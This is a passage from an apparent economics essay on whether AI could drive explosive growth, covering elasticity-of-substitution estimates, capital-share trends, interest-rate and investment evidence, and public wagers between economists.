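Growth could also become explosive long before capital's share of income reached 80 percent. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output grows by 15 percent in the year to January 2030, when capital earns only 55 percent of income. By then the share has risen by about 4 percentage points a year since mid-2026, nine times as fast as in Nordhaus's trend. Anyone tracking the share would notice the rise, but only while growth was already accelerating.

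The capital share can also rise when no singularity is approaching. Nordhaus's measure includes income from housing and part of the earnings of the self-employed, and he treats his estimate of the increase as an upper limit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes scenarios in which AI's share of income rises at first, then falls back towards zero because people's thinking remains essential and scarce. During the rise, the data would look much as they would at the start of a transformation.

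Nordhaus expected a gentler transition, in which the decline of labour's share "will flash warning signals" and leave people time to consider how society should adapt. That is reasonable if σ is slightly above 1 and capital improves steadily, since growth in the first table's economy takes about 50 years to rise from 4 percent to 20. It is much less reasonable if the transition takes five years. His article was published in 2021, but some of its data seem to end around 2012, a delay longer than that entire transition. Monthly updates remove most of the delay, but official statisticians still revise productivity and capital figures for years afterwards.

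The indicator most likely to move early is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital, including those at every supplier. The Stanford lab tracks this share, a measure Nordhaus didn't have. Suppose a device sells for $100. Its maker pays $30 to owners of capital and $30 to workers, and the remaining $40 goes to suppliers, who split it equally between capital and labour. Capital's share is then 50 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could make more machines with no human labour at any stage, as growth by copying machines requires.

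A rise in this share would show up in electronics factories and their suppliers before it affected the whole economy. It would also be harder to explain away than a rise in the national capital share, although unusually high profits at a chipmaker could still distort it. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its level earlier in the century. Trammell, whose theoretical work finds explosive growth plausible, wrote in an earlier version of *Tracking the economic singularity* that the macroeconomic data still contained little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

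## Estimates of how easily machines substitute for labour

Nordhaus's estimates of σ fell on both sides of 1, and so do other economists'. They disagree partly because "elasticity of substitution" refers to four different quantities in the dispute over explosive growth, and people often use evidence about one to argue about another.

A translation company illustrates three of the four elasticities. Over the years it may spend more on computers and less on staff, which is substitution between capital and labour. It can't make up for badly negotiated contracts by translating more pages, so its tasks substitute poorly for each other. But AI may translate a given page as well as a person does, which is substitution within a task. The fourth elasticity measures how easily the company that built the AI can make up for a shortage of chips by employing more researchers.

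| Elasticity between | What a high value would mean | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour in the whole economy | Building more machines can drive growth by itself | Nordhaus; Trammell and Korinek |
| One task and another | Tasks that stay human hold back output less | Jones and Tonetti; Korinek and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues |
| AI and a worker within a task | Firms can hand the whole task to AI | Task-based models, which usually assume perfect substitution |
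| Computing power and researchers in AI research | More AI researchers speed up progress even if the stock of chips is fixed | Models of an explosion in software alone |

### Capital and labour

Economists estimate the first elasticity by looking at how firms respond when wages rise relative to the cost of using capital. If firms then use much more capital per worker, σ is high. But technology changes at the same time:

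growth of K/L = σ × growth of W/R + (1 − σ) × growth of A_L/A_K.

Here K/L is capital per worker, W/R is the wage relative to the cost of renting capital, and A_L/A_K is the productivity of labour relative to that of capital, which nobody can observe directly.

*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that American capital per worker grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2021, while wages relative to capital costs grew by 0.9 percent. If the productivity of labour relative to capital didn't change, the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. If labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's, σ is 0.5. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and a co-author showed in 1978 that such data can't distinguish between these two possibilities without a further assumption.

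Young makes what he calls the "heroic" assumption that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and materials are unrelated. He fits twelve versions of a model to 61 American industries. The two that fit best put σ between 0.42 and 0.48. Versions that combine the inputs in the same way but require σ to be above 1 put it at about 1.5 to 1.6 and fit worse. The evidence against a σ above 1 is weaker than the narrow range of the best estimates suggests, because it depends entirely on how income shares move over time. When Young fixes each input's share of income at its average, a σ of 0.57 and a σ of 1.46 fit equally well.

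The best-known estimate above 1 comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who compared countries in a 2014 paper. Labour's share of income had fallen in many of them while investment goods became cheaper, and cheaper capital can explain such a fall only if σ is above 1. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who studied American manufacturing, found a value below 1. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the gap to Karabarbounis and Neiman's assumption that changes in technology are unrelated to changes in prices. Oberfield and Raval don't assume this. If the countries where machines became cheaper also automated more, Karabarbounis and Neiman would be attributing an effect of automation to cheaper machines, and their estimate of σ would be too high.

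*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, but it falls to 0.3 after they allow for publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that ignore how firms choose their capital. According to Young, correcting for publication bias alone gives about 0.5. The further drop to 0.3 therefore depends on which methods one trusts, and it discounts the kind of evidence that Karabarbounis and Neiman use. Young also cites a review by Knoblach and colleagues that covers only the United States.

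Growiec and Mućk (2015), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, let σ vary with the amount of capital instead of assuming it is constant. They find that it was fairly stable in the United States until the 1980s and has declined since.

| Estimate | Evidence | σ between capital and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Havranek and colleagues | 121 studies from many countries | 0.9 on average; 0.3 after corrections |
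| Knoblach and colleagues | 77 studies of the United States | 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Young | 61 US industries, 1987–2021 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Oberfield and Raval | US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Growiec and Mućk | US economy since 1948 | 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s, then lower |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Comparison of countries | about 1.2 to 1.3 |

Most of this evidence puts σ below 1 for capital as a whole. That average includes warehouses and roads, which nobody expects to replace workers, so it is a poorer guide to machines that come closer to doing what a worker does. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, finds that in nine European countries between 1996 and 2020, traditional capital was a gross complement to labour, while information technology and intellectual property together were a gross substitute. Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage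 Polarization*, matches the prices of imported robots to the jobs they do and finds that a 10 percent fall in the cost of robots lowers wages in American production and transport jobs by 1.2 percent. In production jobs, robots replace workers more easily than capital goods in general do.

### One task and another

The commonly used value of 0.5 for substitution between tasks comes largely from one study by the economist Anders Humlum. He used Danish records from 1995 to 2015 that link firms to their workers and describe occupations in unusual detail. He treated broad occupational groups, such as production workers and technical staff, as tasks, and estimated how firms change their mix of workers when one group becomes more expensive.

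A firm that suddenly becomes more productive may both hire more people and pay them more, so a simple comparison of wages and hiring would mislead. Humlum therefore used firms' wages and hiring from the previous year, which help to predict current wages but can't have responded to a surprise that had not yet happened. He estimated an elasticity of 0.49 and knew of no earlier estimate of this kind. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) take a value of 0.5 from his work, and Korinek and colleagues use the same value.

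Jones and Tonetti reach their lower value of 0.3 indirectly. If all tasks matter equally and each input is equally good at all the tasks it does, their kind of model gives

growth of K/L = σ × growth of W/R + growth of m/(1 − m),

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks and m is the share of tasks that machines do. The last term also rises when labour becomes more expensive relative to machines, so the elasticity between capital and labour should be at least as high as the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates for capital and labour as an upper limit on σ.

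The limit is only as reliable as those estimates. If the true figure for capital and labour is 0.3, Humlum's 0.49 is too high, and if it is 0.7, both values are possible. If Karabarbounis and Neiman are right, the limit is above 1, which is too high to be useful. Humlum's estimate also may not apply to Jones and Tonetti's tasks, because his few occupational groups are much broader than the roughly 150 tasks they list for each sector. The choice matters because moving from 0.3 to 0.5 more than doubles the gain from free cognitive work in the ceiling formula.

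Data on generative AI do not yet narrow the range. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the elasticity between tasks at 1.17, but with a standard error of 1.64, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to above 4. Nearly all the information comes from one imprecise number, the decline in the extra pay that educated workers receive.

### Why past machines may be a poor guide to AI

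In the same formula, the capital-labour elasticity exceeds the elasticity between tasks by an amount that depends on how many tasks firms automate when machines get cheaper. A more basic problem is that this number can change completely from one technology to the next. Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines.

| Share of tasks that machines do, before and after | Elasticity an economist would measure between capital and labour |
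|---|---|
| 50%, then 50% | 0.5 |
| 50%, then 50.5% | 0.7 |
| 50%, then 52% | 1.3 |
| 98%, then 99% | 7.9 |

The elasticity between tasks is the same in every row. Capital and labour can therefore behave like close substitutes even when tasks are strong complements, provided that automation spreads quickly enough. So Jones and Tonetti could be right that tasks are strong complements, and Trammell and Korinek could also be right that AI will push the elasticity between capital and labour above 1. Estimates from the twentieth century mostly describe machines that took over a few tasks at a time, so they can't show what happens when a machine can do a whole job.

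Automation can also spread because technology improves, without any change in relative prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo show in *Modeling Automation* (2018) that moving more tasks to machines always lowers labour's share of income. Someone who observes only cheaper machines and a falling labour share can't tell whether σ is above 1 or firms were automating new tasks.

Young's figures contain a sign of this. If both capital and labour became more productive between 1987 and 2021, σ must have been above 1.38, which is higher than almost every estimate. With his preferred values, the measured productivity of capital fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percent a year. Since machines were hardly getting worse, a better explanation is that automation spread the available capital over more tasks, so that each task had less of it. In one of Young's two best models, this shift explains at most a third of TFP growth,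 while in the other it can explain all of it.

The elasticity also differs between firms and the whole economy. Raval estimates 0.3 to 0.5 for individual manufacturing plants, while he and Oberfield find 0.5 to 0.7 in the aggregate. The aggregate figure is higher because when labour becomes more expensive, plants change how they produce and customers also switch to products that need less labour. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that firms that can't substitute at all can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1. Growth models use the elasticity for the whole economy, which even a perfect estimate of how one company uses AI would not directly give.

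### Computing's share of income

Economists who expect slow growth can reply that computing has already been such an experiment. It became vastly cheaper, yet Jones and Tonetti found that its share of income has fallen since the late 1990s. Jones sums up the pattern as "rapid price declines dominate".

However, the fall is smaller than a σ of 0.3 would suggest. Suppose that computing became 10 percent cheaper a year relative to everything else for 25 years after 2000. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses, its share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.7 percent. The actual fall, to 3.0 percent, implies a σ of about 0.86. The share probably fell less because computers kept taking over new tasks. New uses for computing still failed to keep pace with falling prices, but that doesn't show that they never could, and new uses for AI might emerge much faster.

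The result may also depend on what counts as computing. In Nordhaus's data, information equipment lost share while intellectual property gained it. Jerbashian found substitution for the two combined.

The Australian economist John Quiggin applies the argument to the current boom. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he asks whether demand for computation will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres that technology companies are building. This depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Quiggin says this elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy.

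Small departures of the elasticity from 1 matter because the price of computation falls so fast. If the price halves every year, an elasticity of 0.9 means that spending falls by about 7 percent a year and halves in a decade, while an elasticity of 1.1 means that it doubles in a decade. Nordhaus's regression for consumer goods in general gave an elasticity of about 0.8, but it covered mostly ordinary products.

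Quiggin describes two outcomes. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. If AI transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but changes others little, society still benefits, but investors lose most of the money they put into data centres. At the end of November 2026 he found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but said nobody could be sure. His argument is stronger as a warning to investors than as evidence against explosive growth, because the past elasticity of demand reflects what people used past computers for, and AI that can do a new kind of work raises demand at any given price.

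### AI and workers within a task

Task-based models usually assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. Whether this holds depends on how tasks are divided. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures how much of the labour in a task AI can replace. When the task is to sort items into two categories, a small system replaces 80 percent of the labour and a medium-sized one 91 percent. Scaling up has diminishing returns. With 500 categories, 1 percent more training raises the replaceable share by 0.54 percent for a small system but by only 0.11 percent for a medium-sized one. If a person must still handle the remaining cases, AI is a perfect substitute for most of the task and a complement to the rest. A model that treats the whole task as automated would leave out this bottleneck.

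The same machine can also replace some workers and help others. Humlum found that when Danish manufacturers adopted robots, their sales rose by about 20 percent and their total wage bill by 8 percent. Total pay to production workers fell by about 20 percent, while total pay to engineers and other technical staff rose by about 30 percent.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review signs that generative AI is substituting for labour in particular kinds of work. Demand for writing and translation on online freelance markets fell by 20 to 50 percent, and American companies that adopted AI hired 13 percent fewer junior employees. In Denmark, the effects on workers were smaller than 1 percent. These findings show that AI displaces some people, but estimating an elasticity also requires the price of AI's work relative to wages, which such studies rarely record. More than 70 percent of the experiments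 in the review concern simple tasks, so they leave out the work where substitution is most in doubt.

Recent models have therefore had to assume a value. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets the elasticity between AI and labour at 2. In that model, more AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income. The second threshold is 1/0.33, where 0.33 is the share of income that goes to physical capital. More AI makes human work scarcer relative to AI, which raises wages, but it also makes buildings and equipment scarcer relative to the combined work of AI and people, which lowers wages.

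Wages could therefore rise or fall, depending on where in its likely range the elasticity lies. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) calls this elasticity the pivotal parameter of its model, and notes that Oberfield and Raval's estimates are for traditional capital, not AI.

### Computing power and researchers

Whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well researchers can substitute for computing power. Lacking better estimates, people have borrowed numbers from other fields. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to Oberfield and Raval's work on manufacturing.

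The exact value of σ matters even below 1. If researchers and computing power start with equal weight and σ is 0.83, the value Forethought uses as an example, an unlimited number of AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, fitting ten years of progress into four months. The speedup would be fivefold with σ at 0.7 and only twofold at 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which software alone could produce an explosion. The conditions below assume that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and are stated in terms of β, which measures how quickly software gets harder to improve.

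| σ between computing power and researchers | Software alone can explode if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | β is below 1 |
| Exactly 1, with computing power weighted at two thirds | β is below one third |
| Below 1 | β is below 0 |

The central estimates of β for software range from 0.5 to 1.2, so an explosion is plausible in the top row and unlikely in the other two. If β were below 0, even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

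To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they compared computing power per employee with wages relative to the price of computing power. As computing power became cheaper, companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, which would make computing power and employees strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured the input differently. Because a realistic experiment needs more computing power as models grow, they counted how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest training runs. With this measure, the estimate drops to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

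The same facts can suggest that computing power and labour are substitutes or complements, depending on how the computing input is measured. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing power halves, training runs become ten times as large, and a company doubles its spending on computing power per dollar of wages. Computing power became cheaper and its share of the budget rose, as happens with substitutes, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2. But an experiment at the largest scale now costs five times as much. If the input is measured in experiments instead, its price and its share both rose, as happens with complements, and σ is 0.57.

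This conflict comes from how the input is defined, so more precise data would not remove it. Even after allowing for errors in the data, the estimates are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 when the input is computing power and at most 0.7 when it is experiments. If the first definition were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

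The second estimate has a serious weakness of its own. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training. This fixes the number of full-size experiments at one third in every year, so the estimate depends only on staff numbers. The near-zero result means that companies training at a given scale did not employ fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of computing power. Fast-growing companies might behave that way simply because investors gave them money for both staff and computing power. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong, and they have only 27 observations in all.

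The data also come from years when people did almost all the research, and AI systems doing research might be able to use smaller experiments. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* considers an alternative to the constant-elasticity formula, but nobody can yet measure its most important parameter either.

### What a decisive estimate would have to measure

For the economy as a whole, researchers would need to know the price of a finished piece of AI work relative to the wage for the same work. The price of computation isn't enough, because a cheap system may need many attempts and a person to check the result. Researchers would also need to know which tasks each firm gives to AI, and when. They could then estimate the elasticity between tasks from changes in spending while the division of tasks stays the same. From the additional response as firms hand over more tasks, they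 could estimate how fast cheaper AI removes weak links, which no existing estimate measures.

The price changes would have to be unrelated to how well each firm is doing. An AI company could arrange this by giving randomly chosen firms a large discount for several years, long enough for them to reorganise. Comparing whole industries or regions would then account for customers who switch between firms.

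Experiments could replace guesses about budgets in AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes assigning computing budgets at random and studying how the results change with scale. A laboratory could give similar teams different combinations of chips and AI researchers, then repeat the trial with larger models. If teams with more researchers and fewer chips kept up at every scale, that would support the estimate of 2.58, but if those teams fell further behind as the models grew, that would support the estimate near zero.

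Any such trial would measure substitution only for the work it covered. This limit matters because, as the last row of the table on automation shows, handing over one more percent of tasks has an enormous effect when machines already do nearly everything. The trials would therefore have to include the work that AI and robots currently do worst, and researchers would have to repeat them as the machines improve.

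## What interest rates, investment and wagers imply

Trials like these would take years, but bond investors, technology companies and a few individuals are already risking money on how fast the economy will grow.

### Why expecting riches raises interest rates

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save, as do people who expect to die before then. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this to test whether investors expect transformative AI. If they did, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise long before it arrived. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low at the time, so the paper concludes that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or investors were badly underestimating it.

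The standard formula is

r = ρ + θ · g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With θ at 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If ρ is 1 percent, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies 16 percent. People who will consume 15 percent more next year value an extra dollar then at about 87 cents, and impatience takes off another cent. They will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.16. With θ at 0.5 the two rates would be 2 and 8.5 percent, and with θ at 2 they would be 5 and 31 percent.

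A risk of extinction raises interest rates in the same way impatience does, so a 5 percent risk each year adds about 5 percentage points. High rates therefore couldn't show whether investors expected explosive growth or extinction, but low rates suggest that they don't confidently expect either.

Low rates are much weaker evidence against a chance of explosive growth than against its certainty. Suppose growth is 2 percent for 20 years and 15 percent for the next ten. If investors were certain of this, the formula would put the 30-year real rate at 7.2 percent. If they gave it a 20 percent chance and otherwise expected 2 percent growth throughout, the rate would be 3.5 percent, half a point above its usual level. A 30-year bond would keep its full value to them in the other 80 percent of cases, which limits how far its price can fall. Even a 20 percent chance of limitless wealth or extinction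 could raise the rate by at most 0.8 points.

The formula also has exceptions. People may save more as a precaution if AI might leave some of them much poorer. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. New products could also keep an extra dollar valuable by giving rich people more things worth buying.

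### Evidence across countries

The same three economists checked the link between growth and interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the same ten years, using data from up to 89 countries. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds where a country issued them, and elsewhere subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields.

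When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 points, depending on the data and the period, and by 0.53 on average. At that average, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 15 percent would add about 7 points to the real rate, instead of the 13 it would add if the two rose one-for-one. This is still far more than rates ordinarily move, but it extrapolates from very small changes. When comparing consecutive surveys, the economists excluded any change in expected growth of more than half a point.

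Changes in expected growth explained only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in changes in real interest rates. Other factors account for most of the movement in rates, so a modest rise is a poor guide to investors' expectations of growth.

### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen since the first version of the test. The yield on ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. It reached 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95 percent a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year real yield touched 3.02 percent in August, a level not seen for 25 years, according to Kotok (*The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

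Ordinary 30-year Treasury yields, which include expected inflation, rose from 4.63 percent in February to 5.66 percent in early October, then fell to 5.30 percent by 23 November (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so fear of inflation doesn't explain most of it.

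If the whole increase of about 1.35 points since 2022 came from higher growth expectations, investors would expect growth to be 1.35 points faster with θ at 1, and about 2.5 points faster with θ at 0.53. They would then expect growth of roughly 3.5 to 4.5 percent, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline and far below 15 percent.

Even that probably reads too much into the rise. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin attributes much of the increase since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation. Technology companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Meta alone issued a bond of about $27 billion. AI is driving that borrowing, but companies could borrow this much because they expect profits, without expecting the whole economy to boom. Halperin thinks interest rates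 show that markets don't confidently expect 30 percent growth in the near future, but says that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in them.

### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) finds that long-term yields fell around the release of major AI models. It examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released one. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen.

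Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier. To see whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates and corrected for the number of bonds tested. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change as unusual as the one for all 30 releases would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Over 30 days, it would arise by chance 13 percent of the time.

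In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that much more pessimistic about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

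One possibility is that AI enriches people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Another possibility is that AI gains go to wealthy households, which save more of their income. Faster growth could also make government debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

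*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) makes the finding harder to interpret. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases but rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the combined effect was roughly zero. Since both kinds of model use similar technology, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI rather than how much growth it will bring. The release dates may also coincide with other news.

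These studies weaken the interest-rate test, because if good news about AI can lower yields, investors could expect a boom even when yields are low. The studies don't show that investors expect slow growth.

### What technology companies' spending implies

Companies that build data centres lose money if demand for AI doesn't grow enough to pay for them. Wachter and Wachter use this to infer how large a productivity boom managers must expect. They study Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022. They assume this was just enough to replace equipment as it wore out. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of capital ($155 billion / 0.25).

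The five companies' investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including forecasts for the last two years. In the model, the amount of capital companies want rises in proportion to AI productivity. If productivity is multiplied by x, they spend

620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x)

billion dollars over the four years. They replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, expand it x-fold, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Setting the total equal to $2,452 billion gives an x of 2.7.

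The spending determines only the size of the boom, not the odds of further booms. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, because 50 percent represents the greatest uncertainty.

| Further booms by 2030 | Assumed probability | AI's share of output | Gain in GDP from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
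| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

A gain of 58 percent spread evenly over seven years adds 6.8 percentage points a year. But most of the gain would follow the booms of 2029 and 2030. If the economy adjusted to them within two years, AI would add about 22 points a year during that time, and if it took four years, about 11. So one row of the table could include a short period of explosive growth, but that row's 25 percent probability comes from multiplying two assumed 50 percent chances and isn't evidence of how likely such growth is.

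Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the yearly chance of a boom after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1 percent of share prices in May 2026. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent yearly chance of a 2.7-fold boom gives average growth of 0.04 × 1.7, or roughly 7 percent, which becomes the growth rate of the whole economy once AI dominates it. This calculation attributes all the dividend growth to AI and depends heavily on the required return, which they partly assume. If investors required 6 percent, the implied chance of a boom would fall to about 3 percent a year.

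The estimated size of the boom depends on what managers believe, and they could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each AI company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. In slides on the paper, Wachter and Wachter treat 2.7 as an upper limit if managers are too optimistic, and warn that without a boom the investment would be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". The estimate is less sensitive to the spending forecasts. If spending in 2027 stayed at its 2026 level instead of rising to $1,090 billion, x would be 2.4.

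The model also shows that interest rates might provide little evidence about rare booms. With moderately risk-averse investors, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI makes up nearly the whole economy, because these investors plan mainly for the years in which no boom arrives.

### The fall in AI shares

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The fall is evidence that investors became less confident about the companies' profits or demanded a higher return for holding the shares, but it is poor evidence about economic growth.

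Chow and colleagues explain why share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth may raise profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could fall on good news about growth. The profits might also go to private companies, customers or governments. Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 8 percent and expected growth of 7 percent, which makes a share price equal to the dividend divided by 1 percent. If the required return rises to 8.25 percent and expected growth stays the same, the price falls by 20 percent.

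The fall in share prices could still affect growth by making data centres harder to finance. Cuts to the companies' 2027 investment plans would therefore be a clearer warning than the fall itself, and would directly lower Wachter and Wachter's estimate.

### The wager of August 2026 and earlier bets

Some of the people in this dispute have bet against each other. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the largest wager. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level of a year or more earlier. Otherwise Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. AI systems can't be counted as people.

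The wager consists of three bets. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. All sums rise with inflation. Nobody has deposited money, so payment depends on the participants' honour.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made similar bets earlier. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he argues that building permits and other political obstacles will hold back growth however good AI becomes. His opponent, Matthew Barnett, expects AI workers to multiply quickly because software is cheap to copy. They set the stakes in units of the S&P 500, since $2,000 in cash would be trivial after an economic explosion. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also wins if world output collapses.

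| Bet | Condition | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US GDP per person 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output 30% above its earlier peak | Start of 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in S&P 500 units | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

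Karnofsky's condition is the easiest to meet by growth alone, because quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of only 7.2 percent a year. Caplan also decides who has won.

At four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of explosive growth is 20 percent, but that figure is neither man's estimate. Moll would accept these odds if he put the chance anywhere below 20 percent, even at 1 percent, and MacAskill would accept them if he put it anywhere above, even at 60 percent. Both men also chose to take part, and they may value the publicity more than the money. In a large market, people who disagreed with the price would keep trading until it moved, but nobody else can change the terms of a private bet.

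If a dollar is worth only half as much to people after an economic explosion, the break-even probability for a bet on explosive growth rises from 20 to 33 percent. Someone making that bet for personal gain should then be more confident than the odds suggest, while someone betting against it can be less confident.

An open market would not necessarily give a better estimate. If traders had to deposit their stakes until early 2034 without earning interest, a sceptic who was certain of winning would turn $4 into $5. If the stakes were indexed to inflation, that would be a real return of about 3.1 percent a year. Inflation-linked government bonds pay almost as much. The market's probability could therefore stay near 19 percent even if every trader with money to spare was sure that explosive growth would not happen.

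## How the economics profession has received these models

Most economists took up the subject of explosive growth late. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but he expected no great acceleration in growth. When Nordhaus wrote the first draft of his singularity paper fifty years later, he found almost nothing on the subject in modern macroeconomics.

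Korinek spent his early career on financial crises and switched to AI in 2015. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he made sure his future colleagues at the University of Virginia knew about the change before he moved there, and they supported him. In 2017 the NBER, the main American network for academic research in economics, held its first conference on the economics of AI. The resulting volume, published in 2019, contains the chapter in which Aghion, Jones and Jones set out the conditions for a singularity.

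### Benjamin Jones's review of the Davidson report

Tom Davidson wrote his 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, and academic economists reviewed it. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists who wrote the 2019 chapter, praised the report as balanced. He accepted its central logic, in which AI replaces labour with something an economy can accumulate, and agreed that growth had accelerated enormously in the past. But he thought growth of 30 percent a year by 2100 "very unlikely" and declined to give a numerical probability.

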